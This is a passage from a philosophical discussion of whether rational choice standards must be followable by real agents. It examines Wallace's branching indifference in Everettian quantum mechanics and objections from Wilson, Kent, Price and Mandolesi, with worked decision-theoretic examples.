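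Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, describes how some other utilitarians respond to the complaint that their theory is not "action-guiding" by replacing actual utility with expected utility. This helps when the problem is ignorance of the future, but it does not make the theory easy to use, since people can rarely list all their alternatives, let alone attach a probability to every outcome of each one.

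There is a position between these two. In *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, Väyrynen considers the norm that, other things being roughly equal, an ethical theory is better to the extent that it provides adequate guidance. He argues that autonomy and fairness explain this norm better than "ought implies can" does. If something similar is true of rational choice, the fact that nobody can follow a strategy counts against it but does not rule it out, and someone with strong enough reasons to count branches could accept that drawback.

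To some extent, decision theorists already apply this distinction to rational choice as well as right action, since they treat expected utility as a standard and do not expect agents to calculate it. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) sees no reason to think that even ideally rational people would consciously do so. But meeting a standard without thinking about it is different from having nothing in oneself, conscious or not, that could make one meet it. Schwarz describes decision theory as "internalist", which means roughly that a local computational process should in principle be able to implement its rules, with an output that depends on the agent's surroundings only through her beliefs. A standard like Bales's, on which the actual consequences make an act right, does not meet this condition.

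There is also a difference between rightness and rationality. When someone hands over rat poison in good faith, the act can be wrong even though the person is not to blame, because rightness is about the act and blame is about the person. Rationality seems to be like blame in this respect. When we call a choice irrational, we are already criticising the person who made it, in light of what she believed and wanted.

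Kiesewetter reports that, for Wedgwood, a choice is *correct* if the chosen course of action is feasible and good, and *rational* if it minimises expected incorrectness. A trader who picks a share at random and sees it soar has chosen correctly but perhaps not rationally. A standard that nobody can follow is therefore more naturally a standard of correctness, and Bales's reply is more convincing for correctness than for rationality.

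A defender of unfollowable standards might point out that we call inconsistent people irrational even though nobody is perfectly consistent. But someone who notices a contradiction in their beliefs can get a little closer to consistency by removing it. The trader has no comparable way to get closer to buying only winners, beyond learning more and using what he knows. This suggests that a standard of rationality need not be attainable, but people must be able to tell how to get closer to it.

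Even reliable success may not be enough for rationality. Wedgwood imagines a neuroscientist who tampers with your brain so that you believe whatever you are considering. If you consider a logical truth you will believe it, but only by a fluke. To be guided, he says, you need a general disposition to believe what is rational in your situation. Hasan objects with the case of Truelog, who has a chip that gives him very reliable beliefs about logic. From Truelog's perspective it is "dumb luck" that he is right, and Hasan thinks his beliefs are not justified. A trader who unknowingly had such a chip for share prices would carry out the adviser's rule every day, but if Hasan is right about Truelog, he would not be trading rationally. The case is consistent with the requirement, which gives only a necessary condition, but it raises the suspicion that the original trader's problem was not a lack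 of ability.

### What the trader example shows

The obvious way to improve the adviser's rule is to replace "buy the shares that are going to rise" with "buy the shares that offer the best prospects, given what you know". The trader can at least try to follow this new rule, and it is what decision theory recommends. The improvement suggests that the original rule was wrong because it depended on facts the trader did not have.

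According to objectivism, what you ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not; according to perspectivism, it depends on your own perspective. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* presents an argument against objectivism. The premises are that a normative theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly, and that this would never be possible if objectivism were true. On this account, correct guidance involves reasoning correctly from the theory to an act, which requires the ability to believe things for the right reasons. Objectivists about action must also be objectivists about belief, and agents would lack this ability if objectivism about belief were true. Perspectivism doesn't have this problem.

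The trader example is a good argument for perspectivism, but perspectivism is weaker than the realisability requirement. A rule can depend only on what the agent knows and still require a calculation that no number of steps would complete. A perspectivist can call such a rule rational, and the trader example gives no reason to disagree, since the trader's problem was missing information.

Suppose, then, that we improve branch counting in the same way as the adviser's rule. An agent who wants as large a share of her successors as possible to be winners has to choose between Wallace's two devices, the second of which produces a trillion winning branches and one losing branch. She cannot know how fast each group will go on splitting. But if she has no more reason to expect the losers to split faster than the winners, the second device still starts with far more winners than losers, and she should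 expect it to give her a larger share of winners than the first. So she can apply the rule "choose the act that you expect to give the larger share of winners", even though she can't count the branches. By this rule, she should prefer the second device, which branching indifference forbids.

Wallace would say that there is nothing for her expectations to be about. That may well be right, but then her situation is different from the trader's. If we set that objection aside, the comparison with the trader only gives her a reason to go by her best estimate, not a reason to stop caring about branches.

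### What an agent chooses between

Comparing expected utilities requires first deciding which acts to compare, and decision theory already contains a version of "ought implies can" at this step. Hedden points out that one can calculate an expected utility for any proposition, including the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition would have a very high expected utility, but nobody has the option of bringing it about. Schwarz gives the example of a walker at a junction who can turn left or right. If lifting off into the sky counted as an option, it might have the highest expected utility, and we would have to call the walker irrational for staying on the ground.

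It is harder to say exactly what belongs on the list. In another of Schwarz's examples, you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but you don't know which is which. You can eat the blueberry, in the sense that one of your possible decisions would lead to your eating it. But "eat the blueberry" must not count as an option, because its expected utility would ignore the risk of poisoning. Schwarz considers the condition that something is an option only if you could become certain of it merely by making a decision. Deciding to eat the blueberry would not make you certain that you will eat it. "Buy the share that is going to rise" fails this condition for the same reason. A decision theorist can therefore reject the adviser's rule without any further principle about strategies, because the rule treats something as an option when it is not one.

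Hedden reaches a similar result through a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but cannot ford her creek. If options were whatever people are able to do, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which of the two she was. Hedden concludes that an option must meet three conditions: the agent must be able to do it, she must believe that she can, and it must also be an option for anyone with the same beliefs and desires. He argues that the decisions an agent can make at the time meet all three. Jane's options include *deciding* to ford the creek, and the expected utility of that decision reflects the chance that she will be swept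 away.

Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doubts that decisions are as secure as Hedden hopes. External facts can affect even what you are able to decide, since a demon might be waiting to strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. Decisions as we ordinarily describe them are also too coarse. An experienced marksman controls his aim so finely that he in effect chooses among thousands of ways of holding the rifle, but he could not describe these choices, and "I'll shoot at the target" fits nearly all of them.

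Schwarz proposes that a model of an agent should contain an arbitrary label for each internal state that can control behaviour, and that the agent chooses between the labels. In his example, choosing one label sends the command that normally moves a robot to the left. The robot may have learned that this works with probability 0.8 and that otherwise it stays where it is. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, it can lower this probability to 0.5. The label itself implies nothing about the floor, so the robot can be certain which label it has chosen while remaining unsure what will happen. Schwarz sets aside cases like the demon by restricting decision theory to situations in which agents have full control over their decisions.

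Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, rejects the assumption that agents can infallibly perform whatever act they choose, which he calls "action omnipotence". He doubts that there are any infallible acts to choose between instead. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry even if running would not, so the value of a decision can differ from the value of the act. And trying to act is not always possible. For example, you can't even try to paint a wooden block red after watching someone throw it into an incinerator. Pollock therefore keeps ordinary acts as the options and changes how we value them.

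One of his examples shows how this works. Someone offers you \$10 if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes' time, or \$100 if you wiggle your right one. You have to choose now, and your right finger is paralysed, though the paralysis may wear off. The usual formula gives the value of each act on the supposition that you perform it, so the left finger is worth 10 and the right finger 100, however unlikely you are to be able to move it. If you value the attempt instead, and $p$ is the chance that you will succeed, the right finger is worth

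$$p\times 100+(1-p)\times 0=100p .$$

If $p$ is 0.05, this comes to 5 and you should choose the left finger. If $p$ is 0.3, it comes to 30 and you should choose the right. The two are equally good when $p$ is 0.1.

You may also be unable to make the attempt, and Pollock shows that it would be a mistake simply to multiply by the chance that you can. Suppose you will get \$10 whatever you do. Act A brings another \$10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Act B brings another \$1, and you can certainly do it. Simple multiplication gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, so B looks better, although A offers an even chance of ten extra dollars against a certainty of one. The mistake is to discount the \$10 that you will get in any case. Pollock's measure discounts only what the attempt adds:

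$$M(A)=P(\text{can try }A)\times\big[EV(\text{try }A)-EV(\text{do nothing, given that you can try }A)\big]$$

Here $EV$ is the ordinary expected value, and doing nothing means performing none of the alternatives. Act A now scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and act B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, so A is better. Pollock proves that ranking acts this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can" by their ordinary expected value. In the example, the policy of trying to do A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and the policy of trying to do B is worth 11.

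If there is no chance that you can try an act, Pollock gives it a score of 0. Impossible acts then need no special prohibition, because their score gives no reason to choose them. The adviser's rule loses its appeal in the same way. Suppose one of ten shares will gain \$90, the others will lose \$10 each, and the trader has no idea which is which. Buying the winner would be worth \$90, but trying to buy it is worth 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as keeping his money.

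These theories of options do not establish the realisability requirement, because they restrict which acts an agent compares, not how she ranks them. The agent who cares about branches has ordinary options, such as betting or declining to bet. She can carry out whichever one her strategy selects, but she has difficulty finding out which one that is.

Hedden's theory may create a problem for Wallace. Hedden argues that if an agent's only options are the decisions she can make now, we cannot assess a sequence of acts over time as rational or irrational. He uses this to reject arguments that certain preferences are irrational because they lead people to act against their own interests over time. But Wallace's proof compares sequences, such as a bet followed by a further split that one of the agent's successors performs, and Wallace says that combining acts in this way makes sense only if the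 agent can regard her later decisions as her own. The proof needs both branching indifference and diachronic consistency, so someone who borrows Hedden's defence of "ought implies can" to support branching indifference may find it harder to defend diachronic consistency.

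## Can an agent prefer what no act of theirs could promote?

Wallace's other argument for the requirement is about what it takes to want something. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, he imagines saying that, other things being equal, he would like to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing he can do brings him any closer to that goal, so he has to decide whom to ask out using other principles, which have no connection with the number of atoms. Since those principles account for all his dating behaviour, Wallace thinks it arguably makes more sense to call them his actual desires, and he describes the wish for a prime number as "at best an impossible dream, at worst an empty utterance".

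A human body contains roughly $7\times10^{27}$ atoms, and about one in 64 whole numbers of that size is prime. The number of atoms changes many times with every breath, so anyone he dates will have a prime number of them at some moments and not at others. He can't choose a person or a moment to ensure that the number is prime.

If this wish is not a real desire, perhaps the wish for more branches isn't one either. That would help Wallace answer the agent who wants as many happy successors as possible, and who mainly violates branching indifference. He could then say that nobody really wants what she claims to want.

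### Desires as dispositions

Wallace says that his argument should appeal to anyone who is even slightly "instrumentalist" about the mind. Roughly, an instrumentalist thinks we are right to credit people with beliefs and desires when doing so explains and predicts what they do. In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Alastair Wilson (2013) identifies the view behind the argument as a "functional conception of desire". On this view, what an agent wants depends on how the agent is disposed to act in all possible circumstances. If it is physically impossible for those dispositions to respond to some quantity, the agent has no preferences about that quantity.

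On this view, people can want things they are unlikely to get. Wallace has a preference about the presidency of the World Bank because he knows what he would choose if someone offered it to him. A sailor can want fair weather, even though she can do nothing to bring it about, because she would press a button that produced it.

Albert, one of Wallace's critics, uses a test of this kind. *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007) records an Oxford debate about his joke rule, on which an agent gives more weight to the branches where he is fatter. Someone asked why being fat was not just part of what the agent gains or loses. Albert replied that we should forget about branching and offer the agent two buttons, one certain to make him fat and the other certain to make him thin. If he doesn't care which he presses, he has no preference about his size, and his size must be affecting his bets in some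 other way.

With the view of desire made explicit, Wallace's argument might go like this:

1. What an agent wants depends entirely on what the agent would choose in all the circumstances that are possible for them.
2. If no possible agent's choices could respond to some quantity, then nobody wants more or less of it.
3. No physically possible agent's choices could respond to how much branching an act produces.
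4. So nobody prefers one act to another because it produces more branching, or less.
5. So every agent is indifferent to extra branching that leaves every reward unchanged.

Step 3 has to be about what is possible in principle, because people want many things they cannot in practice do anything about. The sailor's button shows how the dispositional view allows for this. In the preliminary version of his proof, Wallace wrote that a preference about branching would "in practice" be impossible to act on. The published chapter, as Wilson quotes it, says "in principle", the stronger claim that the argument needs.

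It is not obvious which circumstances count as possible. Suppose a reliable informant tells the man which of two people will have a prime number of atoms at eight o'clock, and he promptly asks that person out. By Albert's test, he wanted a prime number after all. Wallace can reply that such an informant is impossible, since nobody could count the atoms in a living body and predict the total hours ahead. An informant about the number of branches is even harder to defend as possible if, as Wallace thinks, there is no such number. But then the preference is impossible because the number doesn't exist, and the dispositional view adds little.

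I also doubt step 2, because people's choices respond to what they believe, whether or not it is true. Someone who sacrifices a goat to please a god wants to please the god, even if there isn't one. Suppose two machines give a woman the same rewards, but she believes that one causes more branching, and she pays extra to use it. The obvious explanation is that she wants more branches. Her choices respond to her beliefs about the number of branches, even though they cannot respond to the real number. The man in Wallace's example is different because he has no beliefs about who has a prime number of atoms, so we don't need his wish to explain anything he does.

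### Branching homogeneity

Wilson distinguishes preferences about what to do from preferences about what happens, which are easy to confuse in this argument. We can have a preference about a future event, though perhaps only a wistful one, even if none of the acts available to us would bring it about. Branching indifference restricts only preferences among available acts, so an agent can long for more successors without violating it, as long as her longing never makes her prefer one available act to another.

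If every act led to the same amount of branching, her longing would not incline her towards one act over another. Wilson calls this assumption branching homogeneity. An agent who knows that homogeneity is true cannot rationally prefer one act to another because it produces more branches. Wilson concludes that homogeneity and the functional conception of desire together seem to make branching indifference a requirement of rationality.

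The preference fails to guide choice here mainly because of homogeneity: every available act would satisfy it equally. Someone who wants to be rich has a real desire for money, but it gives her no reason to prefer one of two jobs with the same salary. In the same way, an agent could genuinely want more successors, but that desire would give her no reason to choose between acts that all gave her the same number.

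Wilson doubts that homogeneity is true. Branching goes on everywhere and all the time, but some processes may involve more of it than others, just as it can rain all day across a whole country and rain harder in the west. Physicists have not found a natural way to measure the amount of branching, but Wilson thinks they might. He also points out that chaotic processes are one of the main sources of decoherence. If our choices affect how such processes are distributed across the universe, or how much large-scale variety the future contains, they may also affect how much branching occurs.

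Wilson claims only that this is possible, but if amounts of branching are well defined, it would be very surprising if homogeneity held exactly. As we saw, a difference of one part in a trillion in the rate of splitting matters within a minute, and any two acts that disturb the air differently would probably differ by more than that. Homogeneity is much more plausible in Wilson's other formulation, on which acts do not produce different amounts of branching in any well-defined sense. But someone who accepts that already accepts most of Wallace's separate claim that there is no such thing as the number of branches.

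### Valuing what one cannot control

Wilson credits Albert with emphasising that we value many things outside our control. Wilson himself thinks a preference order can be coherent even if it is impossible in principle to act on, unless someone gives a positive argument that it is not. The dispositional view can account for preferences about the weather, but it has more trouble with preferences about the past. A woman may want it to be true that her grandmother died without pain. No act of hers could change that, but her wish is not just words, since she will be relieved or distressed when she reads the hospital's letter.

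A defender of the dispositional view could count dispositions to feel as well as dispositions to choose. The wish for more successors may then qualify as a preference, because someone could be delighted to learn from a physicist that she will have a great many. If the defender counts only dispositions to choose, the view leaves out much of what we ordinarily call wanting. Albert's point therefore makes it hard to dismiss the wish for more branches as meaningless, but it does not show that the wish could ever guide a choice.

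Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects on more general grounds. His slogan, "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference", means that an agent can care about anything that exists according to a theory. Price holds that decision theory requires only that what agents care about be real. In Everettian quantum mechanics, the quantum state of the whole branching universe is real, so an agent might care about features of that state as well as about what happens within each branch. Price adds that the Born rule is itself a way of ranking whole quantum states. If an agent already ranks them differently, he thinks Wallace's argument does not apply to her, because rationality governs how we choose given our preferences, not what we prefer.

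Wilson partly agrees. He notes that Wallace lets agents care about some features of the whole state, since the weights are such features. But under branching indifference they may not care about the number of branches. Wilson thinks Price's complaint applies fully if there is such a number. Wallace can accept the slogan and deny that the number is real.

Price also describes preferences about the whole set of branches that do not depend on counting. He imagines that a shark bites off his right leg and a clinic offers to replace it with a reversed copy of his left leg. He is happy to accept until he learns that the surgeons will make a reversed copy of his whole body, take its one good leg and leave the copy with none. He is much less willing to gain a leg by taking someone else's, even if the copy will wake up in another branch of very low weight. He suggests that an Everettian might reasonably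 refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum, at least when the others would gain only modestly.

The dispositional view gives Wallace no objection to this preference, because the patient can act on it by refusing to sign the consent form. Wallace's reply, in his formal proof, is that an agent with Price's concerns can usually express them through her utilities. Suppose a good reward is worth 10 to her, a modest one 9 and a dreadful outcome −1,000. If the dreadful outcome has weight $w$ and the good reward has the rest, she should prefer this gamble to the modest reward for certain only if

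$$10(1-w)-1000w>9,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w<\tfrac{1}{1010}.$$

She will refuse to let even a thousandth of her future, by weight, suffer for the sake of the rest. If she would refuse however small $w$ was, she would violate the continuity axiom. Wallace defends that axiom by the limits of physically realisable agents, so his reply would then depend on the realisability requirement. He thinks this defence is very strong, but grants that one could extend the Born rule to such an agent by allowing infinite utilities.

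Wallace treats a suggestion by Adam Elga in a similar way. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like some of her successors to study physics and others history. Wallace asks what will stop the successors who get history from switching to physics. If they would want to switch, the student conflicts with her future selves, and diachronic consistency rules out her preference. If they would rather abide by the draw that gave them history, then studying history after such a draw is worth more to them than simply studying history, and her utilities can reflect that.

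### Different branching structures

In *Deutsch on quantum decision theory* (2003), the philosopher Peter Lewis argues that Deutsch's derivation begs the question. As Wallace reports the objection, two choices may give an outcome the same weight but make the world branch in very different ways, and decision theory does not require an agent to value them equally. *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* also names Lewis as someone who did not accept the realisability requirement in print.

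Wallace's direct reply is the erasure argument, which also opens his later proof. The argument is that when up and down have equal amplitudes, a bet on up and a bet on down leave the same quantum state once the agent's successors have erased the result. In reality, erasure will leave microscopic traces, so the two final states will not be exactly alike. But the agent cannot tell the possible traces apart and does not care which she ends up with. Wallace therefore compares the whole range of states that each bet might leave after erasure. With equal amplitudes the two ranges are the same, so she should be indifferent between the bets.

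This works well when the bets differ only in which result pays. But Wallace points out two gaps. Erasure will usually cause further branching, and two outcomes may have the same weight even though one consists of a single branch and the other of many. He fills both with branching indifference, the axiom that someone with Lewis's objection would question. The erasure argument therefore can't settle the dispute about branching structure unless Wallace has an independent case for that axiom.

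### The copied solar system

Wilson also raises an "ethical objection", which gives a positive reason to care about the number of branches. Suppose God offers to create several copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe. The copies will never affect us, but the people in them will have reasonably happy lives. Many theories of population ethics imply that we have a reason to accept. Extra branching also produces more people very like ourselves, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether they are far away in our own branch or in other branches.

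One can dispute the first step, because on a theory that values the average quality of life, copying the solar system makes things neither better nor worse. A theory that values the total also has unwelcome results, which Wilson compares to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that for any happy population, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. In the Everettian version, an agent should cause as much branching as possible, even if this is much worse for her, as long as enough of the extra people have lives barely worth living.

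Copying also differs from branching, because God's copies add to what already exists, whereas a branch of weight 2/3 that splits in two becomes two branches of weight 1/3 each. Someone who values lives in proportion to their weight will see no gain in the split. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Hilary Greaves (2003) argues that an Everettian should care about her future branches in this way, but she thinks we should accept this more or less as a basic principle instead of trying to prove it. Wallace wants to prove it, so he cannot assume it when answering Wilson.

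The case is also awkward for the dispositional view. A person who accepts God's offer shows that she wants there to be more copies of us. If other branches also contain copies, she already seems to have a reason to want more branches. Wallace could reply that her choice fits equally well with wanting more copies only in her own branch, and that if nothing she could do would reveal the difference, there is no fact about which she wants. But this reply will persuade only someone who already thinks that dispositions to choose settle what people want.

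### What follows about branching indifference

Suppose the dispositional view is right, and no possible agent's choices could respond to branching, even through her beliefs. Then every agent satisfies branching indifference, which is all Wallace's theorem requires. But the axiom is no longer a demand anyone could fail to meet. A woman who says she wants more successors is mistaken about her own desires, and it would be odd to call her irrational for a preference she does not have.

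Even then, the argument does not support the realisability requirement in general. The trader wants shares that will rise, and this desire easily passes the dispositional test, since he would buy them if somebody told him which they were. But he still cannot follow his adviser's rule. To reject the rule, Wallace has to go back to the argument that a theory of rational choice should guide people.

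If the dispositional view is wrong, a preference for more successors may be as genuine as any other. Unless all acts produce the same amount of branching, this preference gives the agent a reason to choose some acts over others, though she doesn't know which ones. Wallace would then have to defend branching indifference by the guidance argument or by denying that the number of branches exists, or else adopt Wilson's proposal to treat other branches as alternative possibilities.

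## How far may the agent be idealised?

Wallace allows a rational strategy to be an idealisation of a possible one. He has to allow this even for the Born rule, because nobody knows the weights exactly. In his view, a strategy based on the number of branches does not qualify, because no possible strategy can approximate it.

We can turn these remarks into a test on which a strategy is realisable if strategies that somebody could carry out come arbitrarily close to it. Wallace does not say how to measure closeness. A natural measure is how far an agent's errors can make her fall short by the strategy's own standard. The strategy then passes if, for every margin, however small, some attainable degree of precision guarantees that her act never falls short of the best one by more than that margin.

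### Errors in weights and errors in counting

Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a bet pays $u_1$ on heads, which has weight $w$, and $u_2$ on tails. Its expected utility is $wu_1+(1-w)u_2$. If the agent's estimate of $w$ is wrong by 0.01, her estimate of the expected utility is wrong by 0.01 × ($u_1-u_2$), which is at most 0.01. She may then choose the worse of two such bets, but only if their expected utilities differ by no more than 0.02. To be sure of losing no more than 0.001, she needs to know the weights to within 0.0005. The same reasoning applies to bets with many outcomes, so the Born rule passes the test.

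Branch counting has no such stability. Suppose a coarse-graining divides the quantum state after the toss into 20 cells, 10 with heads and 10 with tails, so the share of heads is 1/2. If someone divides the heads part into 1,000 cells and leaves the tails part alone, the share of heads becomes 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. A bet that pays 1 on heads has almost doubled in value, although neither the physical state nor the weight of heads has changed. Dividing the tails part into 100,000 cells then brings the share of heads down to about 0.01. An agent who divides the state more and more finely does not get closer to any particular answer.

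One could object that these divisions are lopsided, and that a sensible physicist would treat heads and tails alike. Mandolesi suggests that some range of coarse-grainings might be fine enough to keep visibly different states apart and coarse enough to avoid much interference. If the ratio of heads branches to tails branches stayed fairly stable over that range, an agent could estimate it, and branch counting might be a strategy the agent could carry out. Mandolesi offers this only as a possibility that nobody has ruled out.

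A strategy is not rational just because an idealised agent could carry it out. In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) imagines people who know that they live in a simulation. Whenever they press a red button, the simulators replace their universe with several successors, creating as many as they please for each outcome. The inhabitants would like to value all successors equally when they bet, but they do not know how many there will be. They know, however, that every universe has a number written inconspicuously into it, and that the numbers in all the successors with a given outcome add up to a fixed fraction of the number in the original universe. If the inhabitants use these fractions as probabilities, they have a consistent strategy they can easily follow. But the numbers have no significance, and Kent sees no reason to bet by them. He concludes that a rational strategy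 can be out of the agents' reach, and that a strategy is not compelling just because it is the only one available.

Wallace can accept that availability is not enough, since he offers his axioms as further reasons to follow the Born rule. Kent's other conclusion is harder to assess. His inhabitants lack only information, and if the simulators published their figures, anyone could value the successors equally. So an idealised agent could carry out the strategy the inhabitants would prefer, provided we may assume that such an agent has this information.

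### Continuity and catastrophe

Wallace defends his continuity axiom by arguing that no physical agent is precise enough to act on preferences that jump when an act changes by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, an agent who follows Price's principle in its strictest form refuses any gamble that makes one of her successors miserable. She accepts a gamble if the miserable branch has weight 0 and refuses it if the weight is $10^{-30}$, but no instrument could distinguish the two gambles.

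Yet she can approximate this strategy by refusing every gamble in which she detects a miserable branch and continuing to improve her instruments. For any particular gamble with such a branch, good enough instruments would lead her to refuse. But no single degree of precision is good enough for all gambles. Her strategy therefore fails the test as stated, but passes a looser one that requires only that, for each gamble, some degree of precision would lead her to the right decision. Wallace grants that one might relax continuity for this kind of reason, though he doubts that doing so is justified. Branch counting would fail even the looser test, unless something fixed the right coarse-graining.

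Kent goes further and argues that a rule with jumps can be more practical than the Born rule. His example is an agent who ranks acts by a percentile of utility. If she uses the 50th, an act's value is the level of utility that half of her future, by weight, falls below. An act that gives 100 with weight 0.501 and 0 otherwise is then worth 100. If the weight drops to 0.499, the act is worth 0, so the rule violates continuity. But in most decisions a small error in the weights makes little difference to her, and she can ignore very unlikely catastrophes.

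Someone who follows the Born rule cannot ignore them. Kent considers a bet that involves small gains and losses but also creates a branch of weight $10^{-25}$ and utility $-10^{30}$. That branch alone contributes

$$10^{-25}\times(-10^{30})=-100{,}000$$

to the expected utility. With a series of branches of weight $2^{-n}$ and utility $-3^n$, the contributions get larger and larger and the sum does not converge. Kent thinks the best that real agents can do is to leave out everything below some threshold of weight, with no assurance that the result is anywhere near the true figure.

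The earlier calculation assumed utilities between 0 and 1. If they span a range $R$, an error of $\delta$ in a weight can change the expected utility by as much as $\delta R$. Kent says that the arguments for the Born rule set no limit on $R$, but Wallace's continuity axioms seem to imply one. If rewards could get worse without limit, moving a tiny weight to a bad enough reward would make any act worse than others it had beaten, which continuity forbids. This limit excludes Kent's infinite series but not his single catastrophe, because $R$ can still have any finite size. An agent whose utilities span $10^{30}$ must know the weights to about 30 decimal places to keep errors in expected utility below one unit. The Born rule passes the test for her in principle, but she could not follow it closely in practice.

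A different defect of the percentile rule is that it can make an agent's choices conflict over time. Kent describes an agent who is offered money for each second she stands in a radiation field. Suppose the field kills her in one hundred-thousandth of her future, by weight, each second, and she uses the 1st percentile, so she disregards anything that happens in less than one per cent of her future. She accepts the offer each second, but she would refuse an offer for a whole hour, because the branches in which she dies would then have about 3.5 per cent of the weight. Kent admits that this violates diachronic consistency, but he regards the case as unusual and still finds the rule defensible for decisions that are well separated. If he is wrong, it is because of this conflict over time, since the agent's limited precision gives her little trouble.

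### Can anyone perform the acts in the theorem?

Wallace's proof also assumes that the agent can perform certain acts exactly, such as giving a reward to all of her successors or erasing every record of a result. Wallace defends the assumption that rewards are available by saying that one can always hand people envelopes of cash.

Mandolesi doubts that anyone can perform such acts. Quantum states tend to spread, so even the most careful act leaves a tiny part of the state outside the intended outcome. If Everett was right, the cash never arrives in some branches of very small weight. Physicists normally ignore these branches because the Born rule makes them extremely improbable, but an agent who is still proving the Born rule cannot use it to justify ignoring them.

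Erasure raises a further problem because Wallace assumes that separate branches never merge again. The usual reason is that records remain in the surroundings. Air molecules and light that have bounced off a detector, for example, carry traces of what it showed. But erasure requires the agent's successors to remove every such trace, as well as their own memories. Mandolesi concludes that one of Wallace's axioms relies on the records lasting and another relies on their disappearing.

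He also tries to derive a contradiction. Suppose one act takes a state $\psi$ to a certain final state, and another act takes a different state $\phi$, in a separate macrostate, to the same final state. If the agent's branch divides into $\psi$ and $\phi$, and her successors perform both acts at once, the two branches end up in the same state. But the Schrödinger equation never takes two completely distinct states to the same state. The argument works only if successors in different branches can always combine their acts, which Wallace's axioms do not say. Wallace also describes a simple mathematical model in which, he says, all the axioms hold. So the problem with erasure is probably that nobody can do it, rather than that it is inconsistent.

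An imperfect erasure would be good enough only with a further assumption. Suppose that the final states of two bets agree except in branches with a total weight of $10^{-20}$. For an agent who follows the Born rule, with utilities between 0 and 1, the bets' expected utilities differ by at most $10^{-20}$. But state supervenience makes her indifferent only if the final states are exactly the same. Wallace would have to add that nearly identical states are nearly equal in value, which assumes part of what the theorem is meant to explain, namely why weight matters.

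Mandolesi makes a related objection to continuity. He agrees, for the sake of argument, that an agent cannot tell very similar acts apart. It follows that she should compare whole ranges of similar acts instead of single exact ones. He imagines a bet on an electron prepared with its spin up. The agent gains \$1,000 if the result is up and loses \$1,000,000 if it is down. If the preparation were perfect, she should accept. In reality, it will be slightly off, and some branches of tiny weight $\epsilon$ will show "down". By the Born rule, and if utility is proportional to money, she should still accept as long as

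$$1{,}000(1-\epsilon)-1{,}000{,}000\,\epsilon>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \epsilon<\tfrac{1}{1001}.$$

But without the Born rule, she may think only that some of her successors will gain \$1,000 and others will lose a million, and refuse the bet. She would then prefer the exact bet to doing nothing, but prefer doing nothing to any bet she could actually make. Doing nothing is also inexact, and leads to branches in which she loses a fortune or becomes a king. Mandolesi suggests that she might give up deciding. Her lack of precision shows that she cannot act on preferences with jumps, but her preferences may still have them.

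Wallace has a partial reply. The steps of his proof that don't use continuity already imply that the agent ranks bets between the same two prizes by the weight of the better one. Given that ranking, she could refuse Mandolesi's bet for every positive $\epsilon$ only if she considered losing a million infinitely worse than missing a gain of \$1,000, and few people have such preferences about money. But the reply assumes that she can perform the exact acts in those earlier steps, which Mandolesi denies.

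Another of Mandolesi's examples suggests that diachronic consistency also presupposes a measure of importance for branches. In bet A, the agent gains \$1,000 if a spin is up and loses \$100 if it is down, with equal weights. Bet B is the same except that she loses nothing if the spin is down. In bet C, she plays B, and her successors in the down branches then play A. If she would rather play A than not, diachronic consistency requires her to prefer C to B. But if she considers only what kinds of successor she will have, C looks worse. Both bets give her some successors who gain \$1,000, but the others gain nothing in B and lose \$100 in C. To prefer C, she must think that the extra winners make the winning part of her future larger or more important. Mandolesi sees no reason why an Everettian who does not yet accept the Born rule should have to believe that.

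### Exact preferences among inexact branches

Wallace's ordering axiom requires a complete ranking of the available acts. Kent doubts that anyone could have such a ranking in the universe Wallace describes, where branches have no exact boundaries. The choice of which parts of the quantum state belong to the up branches is slightly arbitrary, so their total weight has no exact value. Kent finds it plausible that the possible values lie very close together, as Wallace expects, but there will always be more than one.

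To put numbers on Kent's argument, suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that redrawing the boundaries can change the value of any bet by up to $10^{-9}$ in either direction. If two bets differ in value by only $10^{-10}$, which one is better depends on how one draws the boundaries. The agent might call such bets equally good, but this would conflict with the ordering axiom. Suppose she is indifferent between each bet and the next in a series of 101 bets, each worth $10^{-10}$ more than the one before. The axiom then requires her to be indifferent between the first and the last. But these differ by $10^{-8}$, which is too much for any redrawing to reverse, so she clearly prefers the last.

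More computing power would not help the agent, because there is no fact to discover. She would have to settle countless cases arbitrarily, and Kent asks why rationality should compel anyone to do so. He accuses Wallace of a double standard, since Wallace himself objects that branch counting is hard to carry out and needs arbitrary choices. Kent also considers letting agents have an approximate ranking. But he objects that a preference between two acts is not a quantity, so it is unclear what would make one ranking approximately the same as another.

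In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (2011), Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud reply to the first part of Kent's paper, where he compares probability in one world and in many. They argue that his single-world substitute for probability has conceptual problems of its own. Wallace says that his model is artificially precise about branches, and that a structure can be real even if its boundaries are vague. This is a reasonable view of branches, but it leaves open where an exact ranking of acts could come from.

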